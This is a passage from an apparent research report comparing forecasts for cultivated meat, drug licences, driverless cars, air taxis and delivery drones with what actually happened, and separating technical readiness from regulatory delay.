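The bans can't explain the 80 failed forecasts, because Italy's ban dates from 2023 and the American ones came later. Friedrich, who founded GFI, blames scarce capital, bans, and regulators who took years to approve products after their reviews had finished, and thinks the science looks better every year. In March 2018 Friedrich forecast that products would be on sale at a high price within two to three years, which was one of the nine forecasts that came true. A former cultivated-meat scientist who commented on Dullaghan's collection thought instead that the core technical problems were far harder than most people knew or would admit.

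Sales in places that allow cultivated meat offer a partial test of whether regulation is holding it back. American companies have had clearance for some products since 2023, and most states have no ban, but the meat is still hard to find. An expert in FoodNavigator-USA's *Where countries stand on cultivated meat regulation in 2026* (2026) attributes its absence from grocery stores to scale, cost and strategy rather than regulation. This suggests readiness delay, since a product that nobody can make cheaply in quantity isn't ready for ordinary sale. Regulation may still have contributed, because earlier approval might have made it easier to raise money for a factory.

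The forecasts may have added to the delay. Niya Gupta, who runs the cultivated-meat company Fork & Good, told AgFunderNews that early hype drew in investors and companies who underestimated the challenge, and that confidence in the whole sector collapsed when progress fell short of the promises. Companies that needed more time then had more trouble funding it. Forecasts are still being made, and Aleph's chief executive, Didier Toubia, now speaks of reaching profitability over the next two to three years.

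### Forecasters who may have expected too little

Dullaghan and a colleague, Linch Zhang, also asked people outside the companies for forecasts. Their panel was five highly ranked forecasters from the prediction website Metaculus and one cultivated-meat scientist, each paid for 15 hours of work on the questions in late 2021. Rethink Priorities published the results as *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*. The panel gave a 15% chance that companies would sell more than 100,000 tonnes in some twelve-month period before the end of 2031, and a 46% chance before the end of 2051. For comparison, American production of plant-based meat in 2020 was between 90,000 and 180,000 tonnes. The panel gave a 9% chance of 50 million tonnes by 2051, which would be perhaps 5% to 7% of the world's demand for meat. Consultancies such as McKinsey had projected far more.

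Two reviewers thought this too gloomy. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found the method sound but the framing misleading, because the report left out luxury products, such as expensive fish or pâté, that could make money at small volumes and pay for larger factories later. Manheim also worried that the report had discouraged funders too soon. Seinkmane (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, pointed out that the report's data dated from 2020 and 2021. Since then, regulators had approved at least eight products, companies claimed costs below $20 a kilogram, and the field had grown to more than 250 researchers. The panel had given the field only a 52% chance of reaching that size by 2036.

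The panel's procedure may also have lowered its numbers. Members could not see one another's forecasts, so they could not debate large differences. The highest and lowest answers to the production questions were 48 percentage points apart on average. One member gave a 92% chance of passing 100,000 tonnes by 2051, twice the combined figure. A reference sheet for the panel also listed one growth factor, a protein that makes cells multiply, at about a thousand times its actual cost. Dullaghan called this an apparent typing error and doubted that it was critical, since some members may never have opened the sheet.

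These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't show that the panel was wrong. Approvals and claimed costs don't measure tonnes sold, and the earliest deadline is the end of 2031. The reviews appeared in September 2025, three months before Believer closed. At a workshop in May 2026, researchers and people from the industry discussed what a kilogram of cultivated chicken cells would cost to produce in 2036. Their estimates ranged from $1 to $100, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026). Two people from GFI gave $25 and $60. The organisers cautioned that companies can fail for reasons other than their costs, so Believer's closure did not settle the question.

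### Private answers and public promises

To compare the two sets, it helps to score them alike. The meat forecasts were right if the product was on sale by the stated date. The drug forecasts can have the same test, with one month's grace because Doos and colleagues allowed it:

| | Drug licences | Cultivated meat on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | 108 | 90 |
| Event came by the predicted date | 49 (45%) | 10 (11%) |
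| Event came later, or not at all | 59 (55%) | 80 (89%) |
| Who heard the forecast | an agency, in confidence | the public |
| State of the product | late trials | often no approved product of the kind anywhere |
| Products that never arrived | left out | counted as wrong |

The two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether companies are more honest in private. A meat company that needs money and attention does have a reason to name an early date in an interview, and a drug company gains less by misleading an agency that will soon see the true date. But drug companies also apply to a regulator that has licensed thousands of products and works to legal time limits, whereas Eat Just had to win the world's first approval for cultivated meat. Late trials also come after years in which weaker drugs have dropped out, while many meat companies made their promises before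 they knew how to produce at scale.

Different scoring rules widen the gap further. In the illustration with one failed drug for every two licensed ones, the drug companies' 45% fell to 30%. If the meat forecasts followed the rule for drugs, SuperMeat's promise would be excluded because the company has no product on sale. Eat Just's would stay, with delays of 24 and 12 months. Those are longer than the 10.4 months by which drug companies missed when they predicted a new drug too early, but of the same order of magnitude.

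A fair test of the effect of privacy would compare the licence date that a drug company gave the Birmingham centre with the date it gave its shareholders for the same drug in the same month. If the public dates were consistently earlier, publicity would be the likely reason. Neither collection contains such pairs.

The drug forecasts show that companies can be too optimistic even in private. Companies forecasting in confidence for their own products in late trials still named a date that was too early more than twice as often as one that was too late. Drug companies in Austria also gave the public insurers private sales forecasts, and *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* compares these with sales over the following three years. The companies had overestimated sales for 60.8% of products, and the median forecast was 33% too high.

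## Driverless cars

Companies have promised driverless cars for longer than they have promised cultivated meat, and just as publicly. Driverless cars have also reached large numbers of ordinary customers, which cultivated meat has not, so we can measure how late many of the promises were. This section calls a car driverless if nobody on board is there to take over. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, reaches approved deployment when the public can legally pay for a ride.

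### Nine promises and what became of them

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made the earliest promise in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing driverless cars. Mountain View Voice (2012) reported his words that day. Electrek (2016) reprinted the press release with Ford's promise. Lyft's president made the company's promise in a long post, which survives as Zimmer, *Lyft Co-Founder*. GM gave its date to investors, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). China Daily's *Baidu reveals auto-car time frame* (2016) describes an early plan from the Chinese search company Baidu, and China Daily (2018) describes a later one. Out-Law News' *Budget 2017* quotes the British government's target.

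Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave the first Tesla date to investors in April 2019. The second, from 2025, appears in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper.

In the table, a promise for a given year is due on the last day of that year, and a promise for a range of dates is due at the midpoint. If the event has not happened, the slip is measured up to December 2026 or the latest record.

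| Who and when | Promise | Due | What happened | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | "You can count on one hand the number of years" until people experience this | September 2017 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix, October 2020 | 37 |
| Ford, August 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021" | End of 2021 | Not yet | over 59 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars give "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | Not yet | over 62 |
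| Baidu, November 2016 | Commercial use in three years | November 2019 | Paid driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 33 |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | End of 2019 | Three cities by December 2022 | 36 |
| British government, November 2017 | "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021" | End of 2021 | No passenger service by October 2026 | over 57 |
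| Baidu, March 2018 | On highways and city streets in three to five years | March 2022 | On city streets, August 2022 | 5 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis the next year | End of 2020 | Not yet | over 71 |
| Tesla, 2025 | 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year | End of 2025 | 42 registered in all of Texas in June 2026 | over 5 |

Only four of the nine promises have come true, so the median slip is 37 months or more. These are well-known promises from prominent companies, so a sample chosen by a neutral rule would probably look somewhat better.

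Some of the scores depend on how the predictions are read. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began giving selected families around Phoenix rides in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. If that counts as people being able to "experience this", Brin was on time. He also said at the signing that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. Waymo's public service opened almost two years before that deadline, if selling rides counts as commercial availability.

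Baidu changed its forecasts as its engineers learned more. In September 2016, according to Fortune (2016), the company expected a driverless vehicle by 2018 and one in mass production by 2020. Five weeks later it said mass production would come by 2021. The 2018 forecast by its chief executive, Robin Li, was off by only five months. China's industry minister, Miao Wei, had expected large-scale commercial use to take eight to ten years, and Li thought the industry might do it faster. The minister's estimate, which implies about 2026 to 2028, may prove about right.

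Industry executives also moved their forecasts back. When the consultancy McKinsey asked in 2021 and again in 2023 when each level of automation would arrive, the expected dates slipped by two to three years, so the expected wait was no shorter than before. In 2023, the executives expected large-scale robotaxis around 2030.

### Eighteen predictions, none fulfilled

The best-known count of these forecasts comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) includes a chart from March 2017 of industry executives' predictions of when driverless cars would arrive. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) updates the chart. Of the 20 predictions, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025. By Brooks's reading, none had come true by its date or since.

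Like the 80 failed forecasts about cultivated meat, these 18 all erred in the same direction and were not independent, since most of the companies were trying to solve the same engineering problem. The chart also comes from a month when enthusiasm was high, and its creator was already a sceptic.

The score of zero also depends on a strict definition of "driverless". Brooks doesn't count today's robotaxis, because they can call on remote staff. If he did, any prediction that driverless taxis would be running somewhere on public roads by a date after October 2020 would count as fulfilled. Many of the 18 predictions would still fail, since executives often promised cars for sale or fleets in many cities.

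### Scoring Brooks by the same rules

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated forecasts as well, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes first. The table shows four of the five that concern taxis:

| Brooks's forecast of January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with set stops and limited hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
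| Such services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in about 15 cities in September 2026 |
| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |

The first forecast was wrong by about three months if suburbs count as a major city. The second was right, and the third will probably be right too, because Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities by the end of 2027 for it to be wrong.

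The fourth forecast looks badly wrong. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of the forecast, but refused to count it. One reason is that Waymo's app chooses the pick-up point and the car rarely drops Brooks at the front door. The larger reason is that remote staff help cars that get stuck. They answer a question from the car's software or show the car where to go, but don't steer it. Brooks wrote that the companies don't publish how often this happens and that people believed it to be "every few miles". Remote staff also cost money, and much of the case for robotaxis was that removing the driver would make rides cheap.

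Critics say Brooks is moving the goalposts. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread that calvinfo started with a link to the scorecard, one commenter accused him of "rules lawyering". The commenter noted that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, about 28,000. But a disengagement occurs when a test driver or the system switches off the self-driving, so these figures leave out most of the remote help that Brooks had in mind.

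*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, November 2026) provides better evidence, using data from the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses paid rides. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state and made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped, or about one every 200 miles. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so if these stops are as frequent with passengers as without, about one ride in 50 includes one. If the cars needed help every few miles, there would be about one stop in every ride. The count may miss questions that staff answer while a car is still moving, but that is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

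Brooks's 2018 table describes the event it expects no earlier than 2032 as "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today". A passenger who crosses San Francisco with nobody in the front seat gets almost exactly that service, except that the car may stop a few yards from the door. By that test, the service arrived at least seven and a half years before Brooks thought it could. Brooks has a stronger point about whether the business can pay for itself, but that is a separate forecast.

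The 2026 scorecard also said that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. But by December 2026 Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was operating in two cities, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla's fleet is small enough that Brooks could argue this is not yet a "realistic" deployment.

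### Ten years from a clean drive to a paying customer

By the autumn of 2010, Google had working prototypes that had driven ten Californian routes of about 100 miles each without a person taking over. Ten years later, Waymo let the public ride without a driver around Phoenix, where the streets are easy to drive. It took almost four more years to open its San Francisco service to everyone.

Driving 1,000 miles without a failure proves very little about a car's reliability. If a car fails with probability p on each mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so n miles without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile. For 1,000 miles, that limit is one failure every 333 miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have failed about 100,000 times in the 33.3 million miles they drove in California last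 summer.

Proving that a technology is safe takes much longer when its failures can kill. American drivers have about 1.1 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles in total by December 2026, and at its current pace in California alone it would drive 275 million in about two years.

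Companies therefore need a large fleet to collect the evidence that regulators and the public want before accepting one. Waymo got round this by expanding in steps, first with an employee at the wheel, then without one in quiet suburbs, then in dense cities and on motorways. It sometimes reversed a step, as in 2026, when it stopped using motorways for more than two months. Less serious crashes are also common enough to measure early.

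As driverless cars become more reliable, engineers have fewer failures to learn from, which makes further improvement harder. If a fleet drives 20,000 miles a day, engineers have 20 new failures to study each day when the cars fail once in 1,000 miles, but only one every 50 days when they fail once in a million. Proving a failure rate ten times lower also takes ten times as many miles, and major software changes can make earlier miles less useful as proof.

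The remaining problems are mostly unusual events. Brooks describes a lorry unloading a long pallet on a steep San Francisco street in November 2025. The load stuck out beyond the lorry, and most human drivers would have turned round, but a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked towards it to hold it back.

Some rare events affect every car at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. An average of one stop per 200 miles does not show how many cars may need help in the same hour. Waymo has since sent its cars more information about power cuts so that they hesitate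 less.

Brooks also blames the delay on the industry's decision to make driverless cars work on roads built for people, when trains, ships and aircraft got new infrastructure. He thinks driverless cars would have come much sooner if governments had put equipment on the roads to help them. No country tried this widely enough to test the idea.

### What held the cars up

American states permitted driverless cars at very different times, which helps to separate delays caused by technology that wasn't ready from delays caused by regulation. The dates below are for the first driverless rides open to the public.

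| State | Driverless service legal from | First service open to the public | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 | 63 |
| Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 | 31 |
| California (paid rides) | June 2022 | June 2022 | 0 |

Texas passed a law in 2017 that let cars run without a driver, required no special state permit and barred cities from adding their own rules. Arizona's governor asked companies only to certify that their cars met certain conditions. Both states allowed driverless cars years before the cars were ready, so most of the delay came from getting the cars ready. GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors in 2017 that the timing of taking the driver out would depend on safety (Vanian, 2017).

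California did hold companies back. The 2012 law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules by January 2015, according to SFBay (2012). The department finished the rules for testing with a driver in 2014, but its rules for driverless cars took effect only in April 2018, more than three years late. GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, gave free driverless rides in San Francisco from February 2022 and began charging for them in June, as soon as it could.

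California's rules are unlikely to have delayed paid driverless rides in San Francisco by more than 20 months. The first public driverless service in the United States opened in Arizona in October 2020, and paid rides in San Francisco began 20 months later. The rules probably caused less delay than that, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than a Phoenix suburb's. GM missed its 2019 date by about 30 months even in San Francisco, its first city, so by this estimate its cars were not ready for at least ten of those months.

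Tesla's shortfall in Texas is also a readiness delay. It began offering the public rides without a safety employee in the car in January 2026, and had about 20 cars operating this way in June. Waymo had 577 cars authorised in the state, Liu reported. Musk said that Tesla would expand after the next version of its software. Federal data listed 17 crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026. All 17 happened with a safety employee in the car, and two involved minor injuries.

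Britain opened a permit route for driverless passenger services on 15 May 2026, eight years after Arizona. By September no operator had completed the first stage in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides there on 3 September, but under a taxi-type licence that requires a licensed driver at the wheel. Waymo had scheduled commercial service for September, but no permit had been issued by the middle of the month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (Popa, 2026).

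The national government issues the permits, but it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date for it, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The Assembly's members doubt that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets, so some of the wait may come from a reasonable demand for local evidence.

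Britain missed its target mainly because the technology was not ready. In 2021 only a few companies had cars that could carry the public without a driver, and none had tested them that way in a city like London. By 2026 Waymo was running driverless cars in about 15 American cities, while London's rules were still unfinished. Institutional friction was a minor cause of the original miss, but it has become a major cause of the continuing delay.

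### How Cruise lost its permit

In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, but the company lost that permission after a crash there on 2 October. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the kerb. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath.

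On 24 October the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had first shown them video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 26 October Cruise halted its driverless cars in every city.

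GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. According to S&P Global, GM cited the "considerable time and expense" of growing in a competitive market, after its cars had driven more than 5 million miles without a driver. GM turned to driver assistance for personal cars instead.

Some accounts treated Cruise's suspension as a failure of the whole industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets, but the order covered only Cruise, and Waymo kept driving in the same city. This suggests that the regulator was judging Cruise's cars and candour. GM was about 36 months late to offer the service in several cities and could then keep it running for less than a year, so scoring its forecast by the launch date alone can make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

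### Cities, cars and rides at the end of 2026

Waymo began 2026 in five American cities and had promised five more. It was in 14 by 2 September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), and added Las Vegas two weeks later. Waymo beat its own date, which is rare for a driverless-car company. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

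Waymo doesn't publish full fleet figures. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives city estimates from Bloomberg that add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 add up to about 1,800. In California, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier, but its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there that quarter.

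Several Chinese cities also have driverless services. Baidu, which runs one of the largest, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in one week in October 2025.

Tesla's robotaxi service is far smaller. Its new Houston service area had 34 cars in October, according to Lambert (2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). In December, Tesla announced that its cars had driven 10 million autonomous miles, without saying whether that included miles with a safety employee on board. It planned to start service in Miami on 10 December.

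American federal law mainly governs how a car is built, while the states decide whether it may drive on their roads and carry paying passengers. The federal regulator doesn't approve driving software before use, but it collects crash reports and can order recalls. The regulator matters most for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, because some of its safety standards assume a car has them. A maker whose vehicle doesn't comply needs an exemption, which the law has limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for commercial use.

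In August 2025 the regulator let Zoox demonstrate its vehicle, which has no steering wheel, on public roads under an exemption that did not cover paid service. In January 2026 Zoox was still running a pilot, not an approved deployment, and was giving free rides to applicants it had accepted in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

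## Air taxis, delivery drones and small reactors

Some American states let driverless cars onto the road with little more than the maker's assurance that they were safe. But a federal agency must approve the design of an aircraft or nuclear reactor, or grant an exemption, before a company can sell rides, deliveries or power.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off like a helicopter and then fly on wings. The industry calls them eVTOLs, for electric vertical take-off and landing. In the United States an operator needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Journey to Becoming First eVTOL Airline* (2021). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an air carrier certificate covers the company that flies the passengers.

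The type certificate takes longest. Joby, a Californian company, divides the work into five stages:

1. Certification basis: the FAA and the company settle which safety requirements apply.
2. Means of compliance: they agree how the company can prove that it meets each requirement.
3. Certification plans: the company writes a plan for each part of the aircraft, such as the batteries.
4. Testing and analysis: the company carries out the plans.
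5. Show and verify: the FAA checks the finished aircraft, and its own pilots fly examples built to the final design. These flights need a permission called type inspection authorization (TIA).

The stages overlap. Joby Aviation's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2022* (2022) reported that the FAA had accepted 84% of the company's means of compliance, while Joby's own progress on stage four had reached 13%. Unlike a drug company, an aircraft maker therefore never submits a complete file on a single day. The closest equivalent is the start of the TIA flights, so this section counts the time after they start as review and the time before as readiness delay, unless the company was waiting for a rule.

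### Air taxi dates, promised and reached

Joby flew its first full-size prototype in 2017, according to slides it showed a planning body in southern California (Joby Aviation, 2022). Its Californian rival Archer promised a commercial launch in 2024 when it unveiled its first demonstrator (Archer, 2021), and five months later it described certification as "on track for 2024" (Archer, 2021). Archer's *Company Overview* (2024) gave the launch date as 2025. When the British company Vertical Aerospace announced its stock market listing in 2021, it also hoped for certification in 2024.

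The table measures each slip up to early December 2026.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joby, July 2021 | Air carrier certificate in 2022 | Received in 2022 | 0 or less |
| Joby, July 2021 | Type certificate in 2023 | Not yet | over 35 |
| Joby, July 2021 | Air taxi service in 2024 | Not yet | over 23 |
| Archer, June 2021 | Commercial launch in 2024 | Not yet | over 23 |
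| Vertical, 2021 | Certification in 2024 | Not yet | over 23 |
| Joby, November 2022 | Passenger service in 2025 | Not yet | over 11 |
| Archer, 2024 | Commercial launch in 2025 | Not yet | over 11 |
| Joby, February 2025 | TIA flights within 12 months | Not before 2027 | over 9 |
| Joby, February 2025 | First passengers in Dubai in late 2025 or early 2026 | Not yet | over 11 |

The only promise that came true was for the air carrier certificate, which Joby Aviation (2022) received "ahead of schedule". That certificate covers manuals, training and flight operations, and Joby could earn it with conventional aircraft. Many small airlines had already earned one. But nobody had taken an air taxi through American type certification, and Joby's forecast for that step, made in the same announcement, was off by years.

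In July 2021, Joby expected its type certificate in 2023 and planned to start service in 2024. In its February 2022 slides, Joby moved the certificate to 2024 but still planned to start service that year. It had absorbed the first delay by cutting most of the time it had set aside to start up after approval.

Joby Aviation's later target dates stayed about a year away. *Joby Reports Record Certification Progress and Delivery of Second Aircraft* (Joby Aviation, 2025) put the first Dubai passengers about ten months off. A year later, *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (Joby Aviation, 2026) put them at the end of 2026, again about ten months off. In August 2026 the company still planned to carry its first American passengers that year, according to *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights* (Ryan, 2026). Three months later it postponed those flights to 2027.

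### Where each air taxi waited

Joby gave both regulatory and internal reasons for first postponing its launch, from 2024 to 2025 (Forrest, 2022, *Joby pushes back eVTOL commercialization to 2025*). The company had expected to certify its aircraft under a route that needed no new operating rules. The FAA then chose a route that required them, and did not expect to finish them until late 2024. Joby also admitted that it had staffing gaps and that manufacturing was harder to learn than it had expected.

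The FAA issued the operating rules in October 2024, about when it had said it would, and Joby still missed its 2025 target, so missing rules can't explain the wait since then. They may have contributed indirectly, because the FAA was also writing special airworthiness criteria for Joby's aircraft, and a company can't complete its tests before it knows exactly what they must prove. The FAA asked for comments on a draft of the criteria in 2022 and finished them in March 2024.

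Joby is waiting to start the TIA flights. It expects the agency's pilots to start learning to fly its aircraft by the middle of 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). Joby's policy chief, Greg Bowles, said that TIA testing typically takes six to 18 months. If testing starts in the middle of 2027, the type certificate would come between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, four to five years later than the date Joby gave in 2021. The company hopes to finish sooner by flying several aircraft at once, but it has not announced a certification date.

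Archer is behind Joby. Its Midnight aircraft switched from hovering to flying on its wings in June 2024 without anyone on board, but by November 2026 no pilot had done this in a Midnight. Joby's pilots did it in April 2025. LA28, the organiser of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, has named Archer as the Games' air taxi provider. To carry visitors there in a certified aircraft, Archer would have to begin its TIA flights by about January 2028, even if they took only six months.

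Vertical has the longest wait ahead. It plans to begin assembling its first certification aircraft in late 2027 and hopes for certification in 2029 (Browning, 2026, *Vertical opens UK's first air taxi centre*). In December 2026 the British and European regulators agreed which requirements its aircraft, the Valo, must meet (Browning, 2026, *Vertical Aerospace agrees joint UK-EU certification framework for Valo*). That agreement corresponds to the first of Joby's five certification stages. Vertical's financial troubles have also raised doubts about whether it can finish, according to Aviation Week's *Vertical CEO Defends Progress As Financial Pressures Mount*.

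China's aviation regulator moved faster, giving a type certificate to EHang's pilotless two-seater in October 2023. The aircraft is simpler than Joby's because it has no wings and flies only short distances, but the certificate shows that a regulator can approve an air taxi.

### Flights that don't count as service

Plenty of electric aircraft flew in the United States in 2026, but nobody bought an air taxi ticket. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) attributes most of the flights to the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), which lets makers fly real missions with state and local governments before they have a type certificate. Beta Technologies opened the programme in July by flying a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. The plane was electric but used a runway, so it wasn't an eVTOL.

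In 2027 people may buy tickets, which will make it harder to distinguish early flights from approved deployment. Joby plans to carry paying passengers under the eIPP once FAA pilots have done substantial TIA testing. Archer plans to carry passengers on a market survey certificate, an experimental approval for showing an aircraft to possible customers. Both companies would still need full type certification for routine service (Ryan 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). Neither company's flights would fulfil the promises of 2021 under this report's definition of approved deployment.

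Joby's documents show how easily a first passenger flight can be confused with a first commercial flight. In the same week of November 2026, its finance chief put the first commercial flights in 2027, while its regulatory filing still listed a target of carrying "first passengers" in 2026. These could both be true if "first passengers" includes the chief executive, who expected to ride in the aircraft within months.

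### Delivery drones: a prototype without a rule

On 1 December 2013 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, showed viewers of the American programme *60 Minutes* a drone that could bring a small package to a customer's home in half an hour. Amazon had already flown it. Bezos said deliveries could not start before 2015, the earliest the FAA would have rules ready, and guessed that they were four or five years away.

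Bezos had reason to expect rules, because in February 2012 Congress had told the FAA to integrate civilian drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The FAA's first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, 11 months after that date, and required the operator to keep the drone in sight. A delivery service can't work that way, because the operator would have to stay near the drone for the whole trip.

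Without a rule for flight beyond the operator's sight, a delivery company has to collect separate permissions. It needs an exemption from normal aircraft certification (or, for a few drones, a type certificate), a waiver to fly beyond sight, an air carrier certificate like Joby's, and an environmental review of the area where it will fly. Permission for one drone in one town doesn't automatically cover another drone or town.

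| Who and when | Promise | What happened | Slip (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, February 2012 | Drones integrated by 30 September 2015 | Still in progress | over 134 |
| Bezos, December 2013 | Amazon deliveries in four or five years | First customers, December 2022 | 54 |
| Amazon, June 2019 | Deliveries "within months" | First customers, December 2022 | about 36 |
| Congress, May 2024 | Proposed rule on flight beyond sight by September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 |
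| Congress, May 2024 | Final rule 16 months after the proposal | Due 7 December 2026 and missed | just begun |

Bezos's forecast has an overrun ratio of 2, since the midpoint of his guess was four and a half years and the first customer deliveries took nine. This ratio counts deliveries made under individual exemptions as approved deployment. If approved deployment requires a general rule that any qualified company can use, the forecast is still unresolved after 13 years.

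The missing rule doesn't explain all of Amazon's wait. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, needed the same kinds of permission but started delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia, in October 2019, 38 months before Amazon's first deliveries. Amazon's drone was much heavier, so the FAA had more reason to worry about a crash and ask for evidence, but the weight was a result of Amazon's design. Amazon received its air carrier certificate in August 2020 and still took more than two years to reach its first customers.

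Rwanda shows what a willing government could get from delivery drones. In October 2016, the American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals with drones that flew far beyond their operators' sight. The risk was easier to accept than over an American suburb because the hospitals needed the blood urgently and Rwanda has few small aircraft. Still, drones were making useful deliveries less than three years after Bezos's announcement, sooner than he had guessed.

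### Why the government missed its own dates

The FAA did act on the 2012 instruction. Its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a gradual approach, with a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 and full integration still to come. A second programme ended in 2025 after finding further problems, and its successor will look at airports, controlled airspace and cross-border flights, according to Daleo (2026) in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.

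Congress tried again in 2024 with two linked deadlines, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had four months to publish a proposed rule, known as Part 108, and another 16 months from publication to make it final. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly 11 months late, which moved the deadline for the final rule from January to December 2026. Measuring delay only from the December deadline therefore misses almost a year.

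The final rule has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. It was still there on 8 December, the day after the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The hardest part is deciding whether drones or planes give way. Many small private planes don't broadcast their position, so drones can't easily detect them. The FAA proposed that planes that don't broadcast should yield to drones in some areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft. That would make drone companies pay for better sensors, whereas the FAA's proposal would leave plane owners to either buy a transmitter or look out for drones that are hard to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026, which probably delayed the rule by some months, and a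 congressional watchdog has since found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

Drone companies had built their plans around the deadline, according to their trade association. Even after the rule is published, companies that now fly under waivers will need a way to move to the new system. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials describe the rule as a starting point for operating at scale.

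### A reactor with approval and no plant

Nuclear power has had a regulator and detailed rules for decades, so NuScale, an Oregon reactor company, did not have to wait for a rule like Part 108. It designed a reactor small enough to build in a factory and carry by lorry. Each reactor, or module, was to produce 50 megawatts, and up to 12 would share one building.

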